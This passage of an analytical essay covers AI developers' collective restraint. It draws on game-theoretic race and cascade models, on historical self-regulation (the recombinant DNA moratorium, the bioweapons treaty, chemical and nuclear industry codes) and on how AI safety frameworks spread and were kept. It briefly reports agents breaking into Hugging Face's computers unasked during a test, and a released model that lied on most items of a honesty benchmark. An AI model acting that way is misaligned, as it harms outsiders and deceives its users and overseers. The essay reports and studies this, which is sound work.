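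Doubt can stop the original chain too. Suppose each developer sees a 0.6 probability that a rival who claims to be holding back is really doing so, and counts the claim as 0.6 of an adopter. The first developer's claim then falls short of the second's threshold of 1, and the chain stops after the first developer. Persuading the second developer to join would not restart it, because two claims count as 1.2 adopters and the third developer needs 2. Better verification would help by raising the probability that developers assign to each other's claims.

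A second developer willing to act unconditionally would also help. If the thresholds were 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, all six developers would join despite the same doubt. The first two claims count as 1.2, which is enough for the next two developers to join. Four claims count as 2.4, which is enough for the fifth, and five count as 3, which just meets the sixth developer's threshold.

Adding up probabilities is only one way to handle doubt. In the two-player Stag Hunt above, a developer needs to be only 50 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, so one that is 60 per cent sure should hold back too. The threshold model also leaves out foresight. A developer with a threshold of 2 might join second if it expected its move to bring in a third. The model keeps thresholds fixed, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink's account of socialisation is largely about how praise and censure lower them. It also assumes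 that developers never leave, though one that joined because five others had could well withdraw when one of them did.

### Few and unequal developers

The best experimental evidence for tipping comes from larger groups of equals. For *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues set up ten online groups of twenty to thirty people. Members met in pairs and earned money when both gave a picture the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. The newcomers converted the group when they made up roughly a quarter of it, but failed when they were fewer.

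A quarter of ten frontier developers is two or three, but the result is hard to apply to them. In the study, someone who kept using the old name lost money and did the others little harm, whereas a developer that keeps racing after its rivals slow down may make money and undo much of what their restraint achieved.

Some restraints do good even if other developers don't follow, since each developer that stops its agents from intruding on outsiders protects some people. A slowdown is easier for others to undo, especially when the developer that refuses to slow down leads the field.

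The leader can also start a cascade that nobody else could. In the earlier example, with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, only the first developer joined. If that developer is the leader and the others count its restraint as two adoptions, both developers with thresholds of 2 join, and the remaining three follow. But the leader also gives up the most by holding back, since it was the most likely to win. A laggard gives up little by announcing restraint, so rivals have good reason to discount its announcement.

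### Models of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early formal model of developers racing to the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. The teams' enmity *e* ranges from 0, if they do not mind who succeeds, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

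Suppose none of the *n* teams knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety level, *s*, by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds *ε*/*n* to the chance that the team causes a disaster, because it wins one time in *n*. The expected gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or full safety if the figure exceeds 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, while five teams choose one fifth and face an 80 per cent chance. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger entirely, so friendlier relations between developers look unusually valuable in this model.

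In the same example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent if both teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time. The models differ in what a team can do with its knowledge. Armstrong and his colleagues have each team choose once, so knowing about a rival can only change how much risk it takes. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms watch each other and change speed at any moment, so a firm that sees its rival cheat can respond. The second assumption is closer to how developers behave, though a firm that hides its progress long enough leaves its rival no chance to respond, as in the first model.

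In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible only when the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. Among the simple strategies they study, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can be stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A norm, or one firm's visible restraint, can matter most in this middle range because it can change those expectations without changing anyone's profits.

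In this version of pacing, the firms don't have to behave alike. The leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety and waits, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Observers who expected every developer to slow down at once would think the follower was cheating and might abandon an arrangement that was working. However, the model includes only two firms, so it cannot show what happens when a third refuses to take part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two equal sides, acknowledges the same limitation.

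The number of firms may matter a great deal. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off on balance. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and less to safety.

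*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of what one developer can achieve. In its model, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Each company takes into account only a third of the danger it adds, but keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner. When the companies race, they put 50 per cent of their computing power into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. The best rule for the group cuts that share of computing power to 0.06 per cent, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

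If only one company adopts that share, its two rivals slow from 50 per cent to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, and this fall is about 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. The rivals slow because the company that adopts the share no longer has a real chance of winning, so each rival has a roughly even chance of the prize and more to lose in a catastrophe.

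When one company slows down slightly, however, its rivals may either slow down or speed up. Gan finds that they slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value a company keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of companies. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. The prize must be more than 3 times that value for three companies, and more than 80 times for ten. In a field as crowded as the present one, a modest act of restraint could therefore make rivals go faster, unless the prize is worth far more than what they would keep without winning.

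Restraint in one area can also lead developers to take more risk in another. Gan argues that the White House Accord, which requires safety controls but lets each company choose its own speed, would not slow the race. If all three companies raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing power, they would also raise capability research to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent.

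These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of the competition so that companies choose the 50 per cent share he started with. More importantly for the spread of norms, each company picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it cannot reward a rival for slowing down, punish one for cheating or offer to match a cut. The 27 per cent therefore measures the effect of restraint when rivals respond only to their changed chances of winning, and leaves out most of what a norm would add.

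### Promises that wait for other promises

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back that binds only if named others hold back too. Its appeal is clearest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a developer that holds back alone gets 0. Suppose it promises to hold back if its rival makes the same promise. If the rival refuses, both race and the developer gets 1, as it would have anyway. If the rival agrees, both hold back and get 3. The developer can gain from promising and cannot lose, provided the promises bind and each side would learn of a breach. Without those conditions, a developer could promise, race in secret and get 4.

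If one developer promises to slow down once its rival has slowed, and the rival promises the same, both can race indefinitely without breaking their word. Likewise, if six developers each wait for the other five, all have a threshold of 5, and a cascade can't start without a developer whose threshold is 0, meaning one that will slow down before any other does. Developers can avoid this by making each promise depend on the others' promises instead of their actions, and by fixing a date on which everyone starts. The mine ban treaty worked much like this, since it did not bind the first states to ratify it until forty had done so.

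If each developer promises to slow down only if all its rivals do, any one of them can veto the slowdown by staying silent, without having to argue against it. The promises could instead take effect once any four of six developers join, but those four would then be holding back while the other two raced. The four might accept this if the other two were laggards, but not if one of them were the leader.

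Vague conditions also make a promise of restraint less reliable. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Askell and colleagues cite this as an attempt to avoid a harmful race. But the promise depends on OpenAI's opinion of a rival's values and progress, so no rival could count on it when deciding how fast to go.

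A conditional promise is also weak evidence of good intentions, because a developer that expects the condition to fail can make one without expecting to have to slow down. Slowing down unconditionally is more convincing because the developer gives something up, but rivals may then overtake it. A sensible compromise would be to slow down slightly at once and promise a larger slowdown if others match it. The initial slowdown would give rivals some reason to believe the promise, and would give cautious developers who are waiting for someone else to go first an example to follow.

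## What happened when other industries, scientists and states restrained themselves?

Four of the best-documented attempts at self-restraint by scientists, companies and governments differ in who held back and whether anyone checked. Molecular biologists put off some of their own experiments in 1974, and a treaty in which governments gave up biological weapons took effect in 1975. Neither arrangement included inspectors. American chemical companies adopted a safety code in 1989 and graded themselves on it. The owners of American nuclear power plants let inspectors in after an accident in 1979 frightened them.

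### The biologists' moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1973 biologists at a research conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider its dangers, and the Academy turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Researchers grew the new molecules in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, so a dangerous gene might spread.

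The letter's request was narrow. It asked scientists to delay some experiments until they understood the hazards better or could contain them, and only to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It also called for an international meeting early the next year. Its signatories admitted that they had little evidence of danger and that some worthwhile work might never happen.

Several of the scientists who called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 were leaders in the field. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had helped to invent the technique a year earlier, so they were giving up experiments they were unusually well placed to do. In terms of the threshold models, the leaders moved first, without waiting for others to do so.

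The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested the moratorium but everyone observed it. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Still, a secret breach would have done an academic little good, because scientists make their names by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach.

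The moratorium had lasted seven months when the meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Lawyers and journalists attended alongside the scientists, who numbered 150 according to the National Library of Medicine and 134 according to Time's *Doomsday*. After arguments that The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes as gruelling, the participants agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories whose precautions matched the estimated danger, but they kept a few experiments off limits.

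In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these conclusions into guidelines. Scientists who broke them could now lose their NIH grants. Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, lost a grant after he tried recombinant DNA on two patients in 1980 without approval. By then the NIH had begun to relax the rules, as the harms scientists had feared had not appeared.

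### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. Britain had proposed a ban in the late 1960s, and President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile microbes and toxins for use as weapons. Unlike later agreements on nuclear arms, it does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

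The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a vast weapons programme. Its scientists worked on antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and other bacteria, which is close to the first type of experiment that Paul Berg's group had asked scientists worldwide to postpone. The biologists' norm held among people who published their results, but it did not restrain scientists working in secret for a state.

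In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the American government suspected the truth but could not prove it. Insiders later provided the proof. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for as long as the treaty had been in force and had faced almost no consequences.

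Nixon's visible restraint on biological weapons did not lead the Soviet Union to follow, partly because Soviet officials did not believe in it. Ken Alibek, once second-in-command of the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, has said that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were hiding a programme. This is the problem of discounted claims from the threshold model. Without inspections, a government that was telling the truth had no good way to show it.

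The norm survived the Soviet Union's cheating. More than 180 states now belong to the convention, and none openly claims a right to biological weapons. The Soviet Union's lies partly fit Finnemore and Sikkink's test, since a government that saw nothing wrong with such weapons would have had less reason to lie about them. But the norm was not strong enough to make the Soviet Union end its weapons program.

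Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and could expose drug companies' secrets.

### The chemical companies' code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt other chemical companies too, because most of the public did not distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership.

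The programme had ten principles and six codes. The codes listed more than 100 practices but not the results companies had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

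King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. American law requires factories to report the toxic chemicals they release, so they could follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of arsenic as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol (rubbing alcohol). They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

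The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier than others in their line of business. Dirty companies usually improve faster because they have easy improvements left to make. Yet King and Lenox found that, after allowing for this, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade, and its progress sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than before.

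The evidence is too weak to conclude that the programme made members worse. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, that method could detect only the effect of joining or leaving during the study, which relatively few companies did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The data fairly convincingly rule out the possibility that the programme greatly reduced members' emissions, but they provide little evidence about its other aims, such as preventing accidents.

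By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had nevertheless adopted a version of Responsible Care, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Judged only by the number of adopters, this looks like a norm cascade. But King and Lenox suggest that membership made careless companies look like careful ones and so relieved them of outside pressure.

By 2002 the industry had responded by replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified, a spokesman told the Duke Chronicle for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A federal report credits King and Lenox's research with contributing directly to the reform, according to *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the Tuck School of Business' account of King's work.

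### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nobody died, but power companies cancelled nearly 100 planned or partly built plants. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because the worst operator could ruin all the others. He found that the companies also wanted to avoid stricter rules from the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

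The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill gave the most detailed account of how INPO works when it studied the institute in 2010 as a possible model for oil drilling. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from rival utilities for that one visit. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site watching the plant's staff at work and in simulated emergencies.

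INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president read them out in private to the chief executives of all 26 utilities. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems bad enough to shut the plant, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a dinner afterwards, before a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

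Utilities faced financial and government pressure as well as embarrassment. Their joint insurance company considered the grades when it set premiums, and it would not readily cover a plant whose owner had left INPO. INPO also met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984. Some staff were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sharper letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut, and a panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The episode established INPO's reputation, though removing the executives had taken more than three years and a regulator with the power to close the plant.

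INPO's secrecy is its most disputed feature. At first it sent its reports to the whole industry, but it later restricted each one to the utility concerned so that staff would speak openly. In 1985 the utilities commissioned a review, which recommended naming the best plants and those that needed special attention. According to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), this was the only recommendation the industry refused. INPO also fought the campaigner Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep its reports private. Rees could write his book only because one utility belonged to the federal government and had to release its documents. Stoneturn, which admired INPO, thought publication would give it more power.

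The industry became safer. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, testified in 2010 that a typical plant had shut down automatically seven times a year in the early 1980s, but that by 2010 it had no automatic shutdowns in most years. Workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to about a sixth of its former level. Ellis was not a neutral witness, but Stoneturn's consultants also found large falls in injuries and radiation doses.

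It is harder to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every American operator belonged to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same years. And the utilities had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor that keeps running sells more electricity. The typical plant went from 63 per cent of its possible output to more than 91 per cent.

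Even two sets of inspectors missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that it had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. Shortly before, the NRC had given the plant its top rating on all 17 performance indicators.

### What the four cases have in common

| | Biologists | States | Chemical companies | Nuclear utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
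| Who proposed restraint | Leaders of the field | Britain, after which the United States gave up its own weapons | The trade association | Utility executives and a presidential commission |
| Who adopted it | Individual scientists | Governments | 130 companies, later 160 | Every American operator |
| Who checked | Nobody, then the NIH and universities | Nobody | The companies themselves | INPO, alongside the NRC |
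| What a breach cost | Colleagues' disapproval, later lost grants | Almost nothing | Expulsion in theory | Embarrassment, higher premiums, lost jobs |
| What happened | No known breach of the moratorium | The Soviet Union cheated until about 1992 | Members cut emissions no faster than others | Safety improved greatly |

The four cases in the table are too few to establish that restraint works when outsiders check it, and scholars and officials picked them out because they were famous. The biologists kept their moratorium without inspectors. The nuclear utilities had inspectors, but as King and Lenox note, the utilities were also few, barely competed and answered to a strong regulator. Any of these differences could explain why they did better than the chemical companies.

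Some other cases point the same way. The Deepwater Horizon commission cites a voluntary programme from 2004 in which American regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulators' chairman declared it a failure in 2008, during the financial crisis. But the commission was arguing for government oversight, so it had reason to choose such cases.

The cases are better at showing how restraint can fail. Responsible Care shows that a standard can spread to most of an industry's leading companies, and to dozens of countries, without changing much of what the companies do. The number of AI developers that have signed a commitment is therefore poor evidence of restraint unless someone also measures their conduct.

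### Which lessons carry over to AI developers

The biologists' letter is a good model for writing a restraint. It listed particular experiments, so a scientist could tell whether a planned experiment was on the list. Developers could describe some of their own riskiest practices just as precisely, such as testing an agent's hacking skills with the safety filters off while it can reach the internet and nobody is watching. The White House Accord's ban on hacking "in unintended ways" is much vaguer.

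AI developers would find the biologists' moratorium itself harder to copy. In 1974 there was almost no biotechnology industry, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech, its first famous company, until 1976. A scientist who postponed an experiment lost some months and perhaps the credit for a discovery, whereas an AI developer that pauses risks losing customers and investors. Seven months is also a much longer delay in AI than it was in biology, since Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about three. An academic who broke the moratorium had to publish to benefit, but a developer can use a more capable model privately to write its software or build the next model.

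AI developers are closest in number to the nuclear utilities. Their ten chief executives could meet in one room even more easily than the utilities' 26, and each would know which company had received the bad grade. The two industries differ greatly in other respects. In a presentation at Stanford, Ellis listed what made nuclear power unusual: a single accident had transformed the industry, its companies served separate regions and competed little, and they used nearly identical technology with no trade secrets to protect. Frontier AI developers sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely. OpenAI would be reluctant to let Anthropic's engineers spend two weeks inside its laboratories, so an INPO for AI would need its own inspectors, paid well enough that they don't leave to join the companies they inspect.

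Developers might accept such inspectors more readily for restraints that prevent accidents than for restraints that slow development. Keeping agents from breaking into outsiders' computers is similar to keeping a reactor from tripping, because an accident embarrasses the company and does nothing for its sales. INPO did sometimes press a utility to shut a plant, or to delay starting it, until the utility had dealt with a particular safety problem. But the typical plant ended up producing more electricity than before, so INPO's success is weak evidence that companies would let their peers hold back a whole industry's main product. Competition law could also get in the way. King and Lenox note that it often limits the penalties companies can impose on one another, and an agreement to delay better products would probably attract more suspicion than an agreement on safety tests.

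INPO's timetable would also be too slow for AI, because a developer may release several models in the two years between INPO visits. INPO no longer relies on visits alone. It also follows plants through regular data on equipment, power output and incidents, as an executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Continuous monitoring would suit AI developers better, provided someone other than the developer could see the data.

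AI seems most like biological weapons in how hard it is to see a breach. King and Lenox could check the chemical companies because the law made factories report their emissions. But a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, and a data centre training a forbidden model would look much like one serving customers. The Soviet case suggests that when outsiders cannot inspect, they may learn of a breach from an employee who leaves, though Pasechnik defected some fifteen years after the cheating began.

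Recent writers on AI mostly draw the same lesson about outside checks. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing the companies that run AI models for customers and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier the weakest. It argues that a claim about what a company's computers are doing is worth little if only the industry vouches for it. The rating follows partly from the paper's definitions, since it counts any scheme with accredited auditors as something other than self-regulation. On outside checks, the White House Accord falls somewhere between Responsible Care and INPO. It requires an outside auditor, which Responsible Care at first did not, but each company chooses its own auditor and faces no penalty for a bad report.

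Insurance could penalise careless developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that the leading developers insure one another against catastrophes through a specialised company, much as the utilities do. The insurer would have a reason to inspect its members and the power to charge careless ones more. Trout does not expect developers to set up such an insurer by themselves, and thinks a law would have to require it. He works for a firm in the AI insurance business, though it did not fund the research.

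AI developers cannot supply one part of the nuclear model themselves, the threat of government regulation. Rees described the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a threat that INPO, the industry's own safety body, rarely had to mention. The utilities policed themselves partly because they expected the government to do it more harshly if they failed. American AI developers have had less to fear from the government. In 2026, Trump turned down even a voluntary 90-day preview of new models.

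## Which safety commitments have spread among AI developers, and were they kept?

The most widespread commitment among AI developers is the safety framework, a published policy that specifies which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under a typical framework, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will filter the model's answers more strictly and guard its weights (the trained parameters) more closely against theft. Many frameworks also commit the developer to stop if it cannot provide those safeguards in time, which is the part that requires restraint.

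### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) writes that its policy encouraged both companies to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind's came eight months later. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic, accepts the claim of influence. Anthropic's influence is hard to separate from METR's, since all three companies could have taken the idea from METR.

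Governments then asked for safety frameworks directly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR found only three frameworks to compare in August 2024, but listed twelve in March 2025 (METR, 2025). The companies' deadline was February 2025, so it probably did more than Anthropic's example to produce the other nine.

The number of companies with safety frameworks stopped rising once the deadline had passed, so there is little sign of a norm cascade. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same twelve companies in December. Williams and Freund still counted twelve early the next year in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Laws in California and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks from large developers, so any later additions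 are weaker evidence of a norm.

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories were missing from the December list. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind, and six companies had published nothing that qualified. Three of those six, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were Chinese. The practice had not visibly spread from the United States to China. All five American frontier developers had a framework, but METR listed none from the five Chinese ones, of which only Zhipu had signed in Seoul. METR follows the signatories, so it could have missed a Chinese policy published outside that process.

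### What spread with the document

METR breaks the frameworks down into nine elements and records which companies include each.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 | None |
| A plan to update the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
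| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain all nine elements. Of the nine frameworks that came later, only those of Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 do. Five of the later nine include conditions for halting development, and four include commitments to run tests that draw out a model's full abilities. Without such tests, a developer may conclude that a model is safe only because nobody tried hard enough to make it do anything dangerous. The elements that all twelve share leave a company largely free to decide how much to do. Some of the omissions are reasonable, since not every signatory trains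 models at the frontier. Cohere's framework, for instance, mostly covers hazards such as malware and discriminatory decisions.

Even the eight companies that METR says have conditions for halting development have promised different things. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Nvidia refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without saying when that would be. Google DeepMind gives examples of when a risk is acceptable enough to continue, which implies but does not state that it would otherwise stop. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, but its chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decisions on release, including "accepting any residual risks".

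The thresholds also vary in how easily an outsider could check them. Most depend on a judgement, such as whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" or "significant" help with a weapon. xAI prefers numerical thresholds, and says it will release a model only if the model answers fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

Every framework except Naver's covers hacking, but METR describes the danger as malicious people using a model to attack others. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody had asked the agents to attack the company. A few frameworks also cover loss of control or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), which is closer to what happened there. A developer could still comply with most of the cyber provisions even if its own agents broke into someone else's computers during a test.

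### Were the promises kept?

The most systematic study of compliance covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders try to make their models misbehave, to share information about risks, to protect model weights and to reward people who report flaws. They also agreed to help users recognise AI-generated images and audio, to report what their models can and cannot do, to research harms to society, and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. None of these commitments required a company to withhold a model, so the study is better evidence of whether developers keep their promises than of whether they show restraint.

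Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for every indicator that this evidence satisfied. The average score was 54 per cent, or 53 per cent in the longer version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

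The first companies to sign did better. Six of the seven July signatories had the six highest scores, each at least 60 per cent, and the published figures imply that the other ten companies averaged less than 50 per cent. This may be because companies that intend to keep a promise make it sooner. However, those six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, and they probably had more to report. Apple also had only five months between signing and the end of the study.

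A low score does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. Some signatories hardly develop models, so that commitment suited them badly. A high score does not show that a promise changed anything either, because Wang and her colleagues could not tell what a company would have done without it. They had to rely on what AI companies chose to disclose, because they had no counterpart to the emissions data that King and Lenox used.

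The evidence on safety frameworks is more scattered. In 2024 Anthropic reported a few lapses. For example, it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and left some basic techniques out of others. These lapses were minor, and Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing them. In May 2025, as its framework required, it switched on stricter protections, called ASL-3, for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

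The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, makes more serious allegations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) sets out the group's case against several developers. The clearest allegation is against xAI, which said in its August 2025 framework that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the limit.

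Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on the wording of its safety framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" for hacking ability. Critics said that this classification also required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not fully put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. It conceded that it had no robust way to measure that ability.

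In the same month, Google upgraded the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new risk assessment after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that the existing assessment applied because the upgrade ran on the older model, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it.

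The Midas Project exists to find such cases, and it has not shown that any of these releases did harm. But all three companies argued that they had complied or that the rule did not apply, and none claimed that it could ignore its framework because the framework was voluntary. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test of justification and condemnation, this is fair evidence of a norm that developers should follow the frameworks they publish. The norm is weak in practice because each company interprets its own rules, and, as Gallagher notes, no independent body could settle the dispute over OpenAI's before the release. xAI's breach was easier to see than the others because xAI had committed to a specific number.

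### The pledge to pause

The best-known retreat from a safety framework is Anthropic's. Its first policy said that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models advanced faster than the company's safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

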